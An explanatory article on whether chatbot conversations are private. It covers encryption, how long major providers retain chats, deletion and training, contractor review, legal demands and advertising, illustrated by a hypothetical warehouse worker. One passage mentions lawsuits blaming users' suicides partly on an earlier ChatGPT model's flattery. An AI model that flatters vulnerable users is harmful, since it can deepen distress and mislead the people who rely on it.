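# Are chatbot conversations private? Retention, company access and legal protection

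## What happens to a message typed into a chatbot, and what would make it private?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers people's requests with text from a large language model, a system that learned the patterns of language from a very large body of writing. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are among the best known. The model usually runs in a data center, not on the user's phone, so what a person types is sent to the company behind the service (the provider). The provider ordinarily keeps a record of the exchange, called the chat log. In June 2026, TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* reported Pew Research Center figures showing that 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier.

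Many chatbot users write about their health, money and troubles at work. No US federal statute specifically covers AI chat. Older law may still protect these conversations, chiefly the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits when certain communication and computing services may disclose customers' stored data, and the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. How far either applies to AI chat is disputed.

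A warehouse worker might open the free version of ChatGPT on her own phone and ask why two fingers of her right hand have been numb for a month. In the same chat, she might add that her supervisor has refused to move her to lighter work, and ask whether to complain to the company or talk to a lawyer first. This consumer chat would then contain both a medical symptom and her side of a dispute with her employer.

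### From the phone to the model and back

The app encrypts her message before sending it, usually with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, so that a phone company or the owner of a Wi-Fi network cannot read it on the way. Anthropic encrypts consumers' data both in transit and in storage. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI promises business customers TLS 1.2 or higher in transit and AES-256, a standard cipher, for stored data. This encryption keeps out strangers but does not by itself keep out the provider, whose systems must be able to unlock the text. At Anthropic, designated safety staff may read a consumer's conversation to enforce the company's rules.

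At the far end, a server decrypts the message, which may not belong to the provider. For some regional traffic from software developers, OpenAI uses a service of the network company Cloudflare for this step. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why it matters where decryption happens. If TLS ends at a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming traffic over many servers, that machine might log thousands of users' requests during a troubleshooting session. Apple was introducing a competing design and had reason to emphasize the weaknesses of ordinary ones, but on any service, someone can copy text wherever it becomes readable, deliberately or by accident.

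The message also goes through safety checks. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers (models that sort material into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprints of files with those of known illegal material. Human reviewers work alongside these tools. According to OpenAI, the classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. When a check flags a message, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and in a few serious cases bans the account. The worker's question about numb fingers would probably pass these checks, but a remark about wanting to hurt her supervisor might be flagged.

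The service then passes her text to the model, usually with the earlier turns of the chat and any saved notes about her. The model converts the words into numbers and builds the reply piece by piece by computing which words are likely to come next. It can do this only with readable input. In an end-to-end encrypted messenger such as Apple's iMessage, only the devices of the two people talking hold the keys, so the company carrying the messages can't read them. With a chatbot, the recipient is a program on the company's own servers, so encryption that kept the servers from reading a message would also keep the program from reading it. Apple likewise says that the model needs unencrypted access to the request, which rules out end-to-end encryption in the usual sense. Some newer services try to get around this with confidential computing, which runs the model inside hardware meant to shut out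 the machine's own operator.

An ordinary chatbot service can answer a message only if its machines can read it. Email and cloud storage do not require this. Most email companies can read the mail they hold, but they do not need to in order to deliver it, and a storage company can keep a file that its customer encrypted before uploading it.

The reply returns to the phone over the same encrypted connection. By then several copies of the exchange may exist. The worker can see one in the app's chat history. A memory feature may have saved a short note for later chats, for instance that she has a hand problem, and OpenAI's *US privacy policy* lists deleting conversations and deleting memories as separate steps. Safety systems may hold another copy if a check flagged something, and her phone or browser may hold one too. OpenAI may also use her words to train its models unless she opts out. How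 long the provider keeps its copies depends on the type of data, her settings and any legal duty to keep them.

### Consumer, business and developer accounts

The worker opened a consumer account herself, and the provider's public privacy policy covers it. People may also use the same model through a business account, which an employer or school buys for its members, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send text to the model. OpenAI's consumer policy does not cover content the company processes for business and API customers, which it handles under separate agreements with them.

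These agreements are often stricter. OpenAI trains on consumer chats unless the user opts out, but it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data unless the customer opts in, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms. However, the agreement protects the organization that signed it, and administrators of a ChatGPT business account can access the content of its members' accounts. If the worker had typed her complaint into an account her employer provided, the employer could have read it without going to court. OpenAI also reserves the right to tell an employer that a personal account exists if it was opened with a work email address.

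A person who types into a symptom-checking app may never learn which company's model answers, and the app's developer may keep a copy of the message under its own policy. If the app uses OpenAI's API, OpenAI by default keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and replies. Some features, such as saved conversations and uploaded files, also store data in order to work. Approved customers can obtain zero data retention, a contract term under which OpenAI does not store prompts and replies after answering. Even then, OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material, some features still store data, and the company may withdraw a model from the arrangement for a particular customer to investigate severe risks.

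Terms can differ between models from the same company. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days' retention if they wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, though the company soon moved to soften the rule. A statement such as "the company does not keep your chats" may therefore be true only for certain accounts, features or models.

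### Four questions inside the word "private"

*Can the company read it?* In an ordinary consumer service, yes, for the technical reason above. Whether an employee does read it depends on company rules and on chance, since most chats attract no attention.

*Can the government get it?* Investigators can demand records from the provider, or the provider can volunteer them. OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with authorities to comply with a legal obligation, prevent illegal activity or protect people's safety.

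*Can an opponent in a lawsuit get it?* If the worker sues her employer, both sides enter discovery, when each must hand over relevant evidence. The employer's lawyers could ask her for the chat directly, without involving OpenAI. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* finding that chat logs had appeared in the public records of a dozen recent legal proceedings over two years. In many of them, the transcripts came from users' devices rather than from the AI companies.

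Outsiders can see a message typed into a chatbot if a hacker breaks in, if the provider leaves a database open, or if a user creates a public link to the chat and a search engine finds it. In 2024, the chatbot provider WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system, according to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

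A measure that settles one of these questions may not settle the others. TLS stops an eavesdropper in a café but doesn't protect against a warrant. A provider's rule against its employees browsing chats doesn't block a demand from lawyers for the worker's employer. But one measure can also address several risks. In Christakis (2026), *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Part 2, the legal scholar Theodore Christakis observes that the same stored conversation can be referred to the police, demanded by a government, used as evidence in a lawsuit or stolen. He argues that all four become harder if the provider cannot read the conversation. He is right about the provider's copy, but the employer's lawyers could still ask for the copy on the worker's phone.

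### Legal demands and legal protections

Much of the law depends on the distinction between content and metadata. Content is what the worker wrote about her fingers and her supervisor, and what the model answered. Metadata is the surrounding record, including her account name, the time of the message and the internet address of her phone. US law often protects content more strongly. The distinction is less clear for chatbots than for letters or phone calls, because the provider's own systems generate descriptions of what people write. OpenAI counts the outputs of its classifiers as metadata derived from customer content, so a label marking a chat as medical or violent could count as metadata while revealing a good deal about the conversation.

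Three kinds of legal demand recur in disputes over such records:

- A **subpoena** is a demand for evidence that usually needs no prior finding by a judge. Prosecutors use subpoenas, and so do lawyers in civil suits.
- A **court order** comes from a judge, but the showing it requires varies. In criminal investigations, some orders for stored records call for specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant, which is less than a warrant demands.
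- A **warrant** is a judge's order for a search. It requires probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and it must name what may be searched. The government can obtain one. The worker's employer cannot.

A contract, a statute or the Constitution may block these demands, and each binds different people. A provider's terms and privacy policy are promises by the provider. They may limit what it does voluntarily, but they cannot override a valid court order, and the provider can revise them. A statute binds only those it covers. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it would normally protect the worker's account of her symptoms in a clinic's files but not in her ChatGPT history. The Fourth Amendment binds only the government, so it would not protect her from her employer's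 lawyers. Even against the police, she would face the third-party doctrine, the rule that a person generally loses Fourth Amendment protection for information voluntarily given to someone else.

Christakis argues that no legal right protects a chatbot conversation, only the company's decisions about what to keep and users' own care. This is a sound warning to users, but it is too definite as a statement of US law, because questions about the Stored Communications Act and the Fourth Amendment remain unsettled.

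### What people tell chatbots, and whether they think it private

The best survey data are about health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June. A quarter said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, as the worker did, and 18% said they use them to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. The health research organization KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of those users, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes.

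Most of these people are uneasy about it, but not enough to stop. In KFF's sample, 77% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, as were 65% of those who had entered such information themselves. Yet 36% of those who used AI for health said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Both answers make sense if "privately" means without a doctor, spouse or boss knowing, even though the AI company can see what they type.

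Tran and colleagues asked about secrecy more directly in a 2025 survey of 300 US adults who use ChatGPT at least monthly. Respondents came from an online panel with higher shares of men, Democrats and college graduates than the country as a whole. About 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more so than email but less so than text messages or phone calls. Nearly half (47%) had discussed health with ChatGPT, 27% mental health and 13% legal matters. Asked whether their chats would stay private, respondents gave an average answer of 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), which indicates mild doubt, though answers varied widely.

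Many users do not know specifically where their text goes, though it would be wrong to call them simply naive. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed a convenience sample of 267 US users for *From Awareness to Practice* and found low awareness of privacy policies. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) interviewed 21 US users who had used chatbots for mental health. Seven believed that a law such as HIPAA covered their conversations, and 17 said they had only a vague idea of how companies might store or use them. All 18 women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), who had sought sexual and reproductive health information, were unsure in some way about what companies do with their data. Privacy settings do not necessarily help, since participants in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*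 (2026) misunderstood controls such as local-only processing and were unsure what opting out of training would change.

In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena chatbot conversations. There is little other evidence on whether people know that courts and police can demand their chats. The figure is rough because DuckDuckGo published the results unweighted and sells a rival chat service that it promotes as private.

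People may also reveal more as a chat goes on. *Chatbot Confessions*, a study of conversations that users had shared by link, found that 60% of the private disclosures in longer conversations came in the final quarter. It suggests that users gradually become less wary. A more mundane explanation is that personal details come up after the general question has been answered, as when the worker wrote about her fingers before mentioning her supervisor.

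## How long do AI companies keep conversations, and does deleting them work?

Deleting a chat removes it from the user's screen at once, but the company's own copies last longer. Companies that give a deadline for deleting them usually set it at about a month, and some copies can last for years. Outsiders must rely mostly on the companies' published policies for this information. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of leading developers' chat privacy policies, notes that consumers rarely read such policies, let alone understand them correctly.

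### What the companies promise

OpenAI keeps the warehouse worker's chat until she deletes it. According to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, this applies to saved chats in personal accounts, including archived ones. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives no end date for Claude chats that the user doesn't delete. Google and Microsoft delete old chats automatically. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini chats expire after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Microsoft stores conversations with its Copilot chatbot for 18 months by default.

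The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) stores what users type on servers in China for as long as they have an account. xAI (2025), which now operates as SpaceXAI, says Grok users can keep their chats as long as they wish. Meta's general privacy policy has covered conversations with Meta AI since December 2025, according to Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025). The policy sets no fixed retention period. Meta says it decides "on a case-by-case basis" how long it needs information, in a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

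| Service | If the user does nothing | After the user deletes a chat | Temporary chats | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No time limit | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | OpenAI, undated |
| Claude | No fixed limit | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days | Anthropic, undated |
| Gemini | 18 months | No deadline in the notice | 72 hours | Google, June 29 and July 15, 2026 |
| Copilot | 18 months | No deadline given | None described | Microsoft, undated |
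| Meta AI | Case by case | Up to 90 days | Not stored on servers, according to Meta | Naidu, December 28, 2025; temporary chats, May 2026 |
| Grok | No time limit | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | xAI, May 12, 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Life of the account | No deadline given | None described | DeepSeek, February 10, 2026 |

Grok's page is the oldest, but ConductAtlas' *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days* quotes the same 30-day deadline from xAI's privacy policy of May 5, 2026. Meta's 90-day figure comes from its general terms, which ConductAtlas also quotes, and applies to any content a user asks Meta to delete. The Claude page is undated, but the privacy policy that accompanies it took effect on September 10, 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

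These periods apply to personal accounts. In a workplace account, the employer may decide how long to keep conversations. Google, for example, lets administrators keep Gemini conversations for a set time or indefinitely, and prevent users from deleting individual chats.

### Why copies outlive the delete button

Large online services store each record on several machines and make regular backups, so erasing a chat everywhere takes time. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from their view immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The user can't recover it during that period, but OpenAI may still have it.

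ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately from the conversation, in a part of the account called Library or Space. If the worker had uploaded a doctor's letter about her hand and ChatGPT had saved it there, deleting the chat would not delete the letter. OpenAI tells Enterprise customers that backups may hold a deleted Library file for up to 30 more days.

Other copies survive because the company has a reason to keep them:

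| Service | Chats flagged for safety | Chats seen by a human reviewer | Copies for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No fixed limit if OpenAI bans the content or account | No separate period given | De-identified copies, no fixed limit |
| Claude | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 | No separate period given | De-identified copies, up to 5 years |
| Gemini | No fixed limit where Google needs data to prevent abuse | Up to 3 years | No separate period given |
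| Copilot | No period given | No period given | No period given |
| Meta AI | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case |
| Grok | No fixed limit where safety requires it | No separate period given | De-identified copies, no fixed limit |
| DeepSeek | As long as it takes to deal with a violation | No period given | No separate period given |

If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety classifier's score for up to seven. OpenAI has no comparable limit. It may keep content that it has banned, or content from banned accounts, to protect its services from fraud and abuse. Flagging a chat doesn't necessarily lead to a ban, so many flagged ChatGPT chats may still be deleted on the normal schedule.

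Deleting Gemini history doesn't delete copies of chats that Google has sent to outside reviewers. As a privacy measure, Google disconnects those chats from the user's account before review, which it says is why the copies remain. Google keeps them for up to three years. Only a subset of chats goes to reviewers, but users can't tell from Google's notice whether theirs were included.

De-identified training copies raise the same difficulty. OpenAI and xAI both exempt these copies from the 30-day deadline if the company has already separated them from the account. Removing the worker's name and email address would still leave her story intact, and a colleague who read about a warehouse employee with two numb fingers and a supervisor who refused her lighter work might well recognize her.

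Courts can also suspend deletion. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that a court order made the company keep chats that users had deleted. Its continuing obligations under the order ended on September 26, 2025, but in October OpenAI was still storing some of the data from April to September.

Text is hardest to remove once a model has been trained on it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next piece of text. It does not store the chats as separate files that could be deleted later. The worker's chat would shift many of the same weights as millions of other documents, and nobody could later isolate its effect and subtract it. The sure way to remove that effect is to train the model again without the chat, which is far too expensive to do for every deletion. Researchers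 have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is difficult to prove that these have removed everything.

Anthropic leaves deleted chats out of future training but does not remove them from training runs already in progress or from finished models. Microsoft says that its models learn general relationships in language and do not memorize specific conversations. But it also tests and filters Copilot to stop it from accidentally reproducing training data, which suggests that some memorization does happen. A model is much less likely to repeat a passage that appears once in its training data than one that appears hundreds of times, so the stored copies of the chats are probably a greater risk to the worker.

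### A deleted chat on days 2, 31 and 365

Suppose the worker deletes her chat on day 1. What the company still holds depends on whether she allowed training and whether the safety systems objected to anything. ChatGPT and Claude have the clearest rules:

| Situation | Day 2 | Day 31 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, training off | Hidden from her, possibly still on OpenAI's systems | Nothing | Nothing |
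| ChatGPT, training on | As above, plus any de-identified copy OpenAI had already made | The de-identified copy, if there is one | The same copy, with no stated end date |
| ChatGPT, content or account banned | The chat | Possibly the chat | Possibly the chat, with no stated end date |
| Claude, training off | Hidden from her, possibly still on Anthropic's systems | Nothing | Nothing |
| Claude, training on | As above, plus any de-identified copy | Possibly the de-identified copy | Possibly the de-identified copy, for up to 5 years |
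| Claude, flagged as a violation | The chat and its safety scores | Possibly both | Possibly both, the text for up to 2 years and the scores for up to 7 |

"Nothing" is correct only if no court order or other legal duty requires the company to keep the chat, and the company has done what it promised. It also applies only to the chat, so any saved memory about her hand and any copy on her phone would remain. OpenAI also keeps a record of a request to erase personal data, so that it can show it complied.

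When training is on, a ChatGPT conversation deleted within minutes is more likely to disappear completely than one deleted after a year, because OpenAI's exception covers copies that it had already de-identified. Anthropic promises not to train future models on a deleted Claude chat, but it doesn't explain whether it also erases the de-identified copy or merely stops using it.

Anthropic users who later switch training off keep their old and new chats out of future training, but this doesn't change existing models. Anthropic (2025) gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to choose whether to allow training, and introduced the five-year retention period for those who do. The period applies to new chats and to old ones that the user resumes, so adding one question to an old conversation can extend how long Anthropic keeps it.

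On Gemini, if a reviewer had seen the chat before she deleted it, a copy could still exist on day 365 and for about two years after that. With Copilot or DeepSeek, she could not tell what should be left on day 31, because neither company gives a deadline for erasing a deleted chat.

### Temporary chats

Most of the large services offer a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history. OpenAI calls this a temporary chat and may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, which is no shorter than the period for an ordinary chat deleted on the day it was written. The advantages are that the user doesn't have to remember to delete the chat and that OpenAI doesn't train on it. Both can be lost if the user saves the chat, because OpenAI then treats it as a regular one and applies the user's normal training setting.

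Grok's Private Chat follows a similar 30-day schedule. Anthropic says it does not use Claude's incognito chats to improve its models, but its retention page lists no separate period for them. AIChief, a news site, reports that they are kept for at least 30 days, but this figure is less reliable than the others.

Google keeps temporary Gemini chats with the user's account for 72 hours. It uses the last 24 hours of the chat as context for its replies and stores the rest partly in case a system fails. However, Google may have people review temporary chats for safety, and it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years.

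Sending feedback can have the same result. If a Gemini user submits feedback on a reply after turning off the setting that saves her activity, Google may still collect her last 24 hours of Gemini chats and keep the reviewed material for three years. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years, including feedback from its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

Meta went further in May 2026 with Incognito Chat, a text-only mode for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. The Decoder reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the model runs in a protected server environment that Meta cannot enter, that Meta stores no conversations on its servers, and that the chat disappears from the device when the session ends. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* points out that the announcement did not separately address model training or legal holds. If Meta cannot read or store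 the conversations, it would be largely unable to train on them or preserve them for a legal hold, but that depends on the hardware and software working as described.

Keeping no record can also hurt users. MacRumors (2026) notes that families suing OpenAI over deaths have relied on recovered chat logs, without which they would have much less evidence of what ChatGPT told their relatives.

### Zero data retention

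The worker cannot get zero data retention for her personal ChatGPT account. Providers offer it to organizations under contract, mainly for software that sends text to a model through an API. A hospital or law firm might negotiate it for a tool that its staff use. OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete API prompts and replies within 30 days. Under a zero-retention contract, OpenAI does not log them, so the 2025 order to preserve deleted chats did not affect customers with these contracts.

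OpenAI's exceptions for flagged images and certain features still apply. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* lists zero retention as one of several exceptions to the normal 30-day retention period. Others lengthen the period, for example when a customer uses a file-storage feature or Anthropic needs the text to enforce its usage policy.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) rules out zero retention for some models. Starting June 9, 2026, the company required prompts and replies to be stored for 30 days for its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and for later models of similar ability that it designates. The rule applied even to customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Customers could keep zero retention for other models, and consumer accounts saw no change because Anthropic already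 stored their chats.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. Each version could look harmless by itself, and a system that deletes each message after answering it would miss the pattern. To limit the intrusion, Anthropic bars its staff from reading the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in cases such as a safety flag, and Anthropic logs each access in a record that the reviewers cannot alter. It deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires longer storage.

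There is a good argument for looking across requests, but it means customers have to accept internal controls in place of a simple guarantee. A hospital that chose zero retention so that no outside copy of patients' words would exist now has to trust those controls or use a less capable model. Anthropic later moved to soften the rule, while OpenAI continued to offer zero retention for its frontier models.

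Customers also have trouble checking whether a provider keeps its word. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), a security researcher found in July that the coding assistant Grok Build was sending customers' entire code repositories to SpaceXAI's cloud storage. In one test, it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. The company replied that it never retained the code of zero-retention customers, and Elon Musk promised to delete all other users' uploaded data. It remained unclear how customers could verify the deletion, how long the company had stored the data or whether anyone had looked at it.

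The available figures on ordinary deletion requests come from the companies. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed 739,248, or about 98%, in whole or in part. This is evidence that OpenAI processes requests on a large scale, but not that every copy is gone, and "in part" may cover cases in which the company kept some data.

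### Compared with email and cloud storage

Email services often take longer to erase messages, partly so that users can recover anything they delete by mistake. Gmail moves a deleted message to the Trash folder, where the user can recover it for 30 days unless she empties the folder first. Google's general retention policy has long allowed about two months to delete data completely from its active systems, often including that recovery period, and up to six months for encrypted backups. ChatGPT's stated period of 30 days is shorter. Unlike a chatbot conversation, a sent email also leaves a copy with the recipient, which the sender cannot delete.

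Dropbox, a major cloud storage service, keeps customers' files for as long as the account exists or as long as it needs them to provide the service. If a customer closes her account, Dropbox starts deleting the files after 30 days, according to the policy text quoted by ConductAtlas. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to finish deleting a ChatGPT or Claude chat within 30 days of the user's request, subject to their exceptions.

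Cloud storage services, like chatbots, can be slow to delete data. The larger difference is that a chat may already have gone to a reviewer or into a training run before the user deletes it. Unlike users of an ordinary chatbot, a Dropbox customer can also encrypt a file before uploading it and later destroy the key, which makes any copy left in Dropbox's backups unreadable.

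## Who at the company can read conversations, and what are they used for?

AI companies check chats with software, and their employees and contractors read some of them. A person may read a chat because a safety system flagged it, the user sent feedback, or the company picked it as a sample of ordinary use. The companies also use conversations to train models, personalize replies, choose advertisements and study how people use chatbots.

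### How a chat reaches a human reader

Users write too many messages for people to read them all, so classifiers screen them first and flag those that seem to break the rules. A reviewer then decides whether a flagged message actually does. If the warehouse worker had written that she could kill her supervisor, a reviewer might have to judge whether she was making a threat or letting off steam. In rare cases, the company may then report a user to the police.

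Someone could read the worker's question about numb fingers even if it didn't look dangerous. Companies collect ordinary chats to find out where their models answer badly, and they pay people to rate the replies. They then use the ratings to train the model to give replies that people prefer. She could also open the chat to a reader herself by clicking the thumbs-down button under one of Claude's replies. Anthropic then stores the whole conversation, not just that reply.

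OpenAI says authorized staff and outside service providers can open consumer chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, handle a legal matter, or improve its models. Turning off training removes only the last reason. OpenAI says it limits access to people who need it for their work and logs each access.

| Service | When a person may read a chat | Training on consumer chats |
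|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Abuse and security investigations, support requests, legal matters, model improvement | On unless the user opts out |
| Claude | Suspected violations, feedback, model improvement if the user allows training | The user chooses and can change the setting |
| Gemini | Samples of saved chats, feedback, safety checks | On while the user lets Google save activity |
| Copilot | Safety checks, product improvement | On unless the user opts out |
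| Meta AI | Work on training data and personalization | On, with no general opt-out in the US |
| Grok | Safety, legal matters, model improvement | On unless the user opts out |

Google disconnects Gemini chats from users' accounts before reviewers see them, and warns users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Microsoft says it removes names, phone numbers and similar details from Copilot chats before training on them.

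### The contractors who rate the replies

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The report, published by the news site 404 Media in September, drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts. The contractors may see whole conversations. Part of their job is to train ChatGPT not to flatter users or talk as if it were human. This training can matter for safety as well as quality, since several lawsuits partly blame users' suicides on flattery by an earlier model, GPT-4o.

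Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before they read the conversations, using a model called Privacy Filter. But the company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. OpenAI warns on the filter's page that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

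The reviewers can also see a summary of the user's saved memories above the prompt. Constantin notes that it sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. Schneier (2025), in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who got ChatGPT to print the detailed summary it used to personalize his replies. It had sections on his preferred style of answer, the topics of his past conversations, "helpful user insights" and technical data about his use of the service. The reviewers' version may be shorter, but if the worker later asked for help with a birthday message, the person rating that reply might still learn about her hand and her dispute at work.

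Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. It does this only with chats from users who have turned on the setting that allows it, and says it removes account identifiers first.

In August 2025, several Meta contractors told *Business Insider* that they had seen names, phone numbers, email addresses and selfies in users' conversations with Meta's chatbots. Meta told *Fortune* (2025) that it intentionally limits the personal information contractors see and instructs them how to handle it. But it also said that contractors on AI personalization projects may access certain personal information as part of their work, so at least some of the access on those projects is deliberate.

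Outside firms also add places where data can leak. Bindley (2026) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Mercor faced at least seven class actions after a data breach. Mercor hires contractors to give feedback on AI models, and its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Workers sued over the exposure of their own personal data, not users' chats. But a company that relies on such firms to review conversations depends on their security as well as its own.

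### The class action over outside reviewers

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent, and that OpenAI therefore misled them about how private their conversations were.

The figure of millions is alleged but plausible. If 300 contractors each read 50 chats a day, they would read a million in 67 working days.

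The suit is at an early stage. A judge would have to certify the class before the two plaintiffs could represent other users. OpenAI's consumer terms also require individual arbitration for most disputes, which could keep a court from deciding whether users consented.

OpenAI responded publicly to the reporting by saying that it tries to remove personal information first. 404 Media asked the company where it tells users that people may read their chats. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not answer before publication and pointed to a help page afterwards.

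OpenAI may argue that users agreed to the practice. It made that argument in August when it asked a judge to dismiss another privacy suit, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). OpenAI said the plaintiff had consented by accepting terms and a privacy policy that "expressly inform users" that the company may disclose their prompts to third parties.

OpenAI's privacy policy partly supports this argument. In it, OpenAI tells US users that it discloses personal data to vendors and service providers and may use users' content to improve its services. Neither passage mentions people reading conversations, so a user would have to combine the two and guess, or find the separate help page.

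### Good reasons and doubtful consent

The companies have good reasons to have people review some conversations. Classifiers miss some violations and flag some harmless conversations, and a user whose account they wrongly suspend needs a person to look at the case. A model also can't reliably detect when its replies are too agreeable, so a company that wants to correct this needs people to read them. Invented conversations would help less, because testers don't write like someone who is frightened about a symptom.

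Critics mainly object that users don't know what companies do with their conversations. Someone who works with the ChatGPT prompts told Cox that they did not think users would imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations. The surveys of chatbot users also found that they knew little about what privacy policies allow.

Tran and colleagues tested what would make sharing chatbot data acceptable by giving their 300 respondents short scenarios in which someone obtained it. The scenarios varied in seven details, including who received the data, for what purpose and on what conditions. Only the conditions made a significant difference, such as whether the user had given informed consent and whether someone had removed identifying information. It made no significant difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. The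 scenarios were hypothetical, but the result suggests that a worthy purpose does not make up for missing consent.

A company must be able to investigate suspected abuse without the user's consent, but it can still ask users before sending their chats to a contractor to improve the model's tone. It could also tell them in the app that people may read their chats. Gemini already displays a notice that humans review some saved chats.

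### Training, and the Stanford study of privacy policies

A company can train on a chat without anyone reading it. The default setting for training matters because many people never open the settings. In 2025, Anthropic asked existing Claude users whether they would allow training, using a pop-up window with the switch already set to yes.

The most systematic comparison of these policies is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University. They examined six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents, including the main privacy policies and the linked notices and help pages. To compare what each company disclosed about the same practices, they coded each document against a list of questions drawn mostly from the California Consumer Privacy Act.

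All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The training data could include health information and uploaded files. Four of the six also appeared to include children's chats, as well as customer data from their other products. King and colleagues concluded that the policies often left out essential information.

They wrote "appeared" because they studied documents, not the companies' systems. A company may collect less than its policy allows, or describe its practices badly. Still, the policy is usually all a user can consult before typing.

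The study's finding on defaults has held up well. The biggest change since then is in advertising, which Meta and OpenAI now connect to chats. Meta has also introduced an incognito mode whose conversations it says it cannot read. In October 2026, Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reported a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI trained on the conversations of millions of young users without valid consent.

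### Personalization and advertising

Personalization uses what a user says in one conversation to shape later ones. If the worker mentions her hand in March, ChatGPT may suggest exercises in May that don't require a firm grip. This can be useful, and OpenAI lets users turn it off. But a remark made for one purpose may turn up in another setting, perhaps while a colleague is looking at the screen.

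Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose which posts and ads they see. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation or trade union membership to show ads. It offered no way to opt out other than not using Meta AI, though users can adjust their general ad preferences.

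If the worker had used Meta AI, mentioning her numb fingers should therefore not lead to ads for wrist braces, as long as Meta's software recognized the topic as health. Her wish for lighter work might not fall under any of the exceptions, so she could start seeing job ads.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US in February 2026. Adults on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, see the ads. OpenAI said at the start that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers or appear near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Under its May 2026 policy, OpenAI may personalize the ads, subject to the user's settings, and may receive information from advertisers about what people bought, partly to measure whether the ads worked.

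OpenAI also says it does not share chat content for marketing or advertising. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI can match an ad to a conversation on its own systems without showing the advertiser the text. But if OpenAI shows an ad only to people who have been discussing a new job, the advertiser can guess that anyone who clicks on it has been discussing one.

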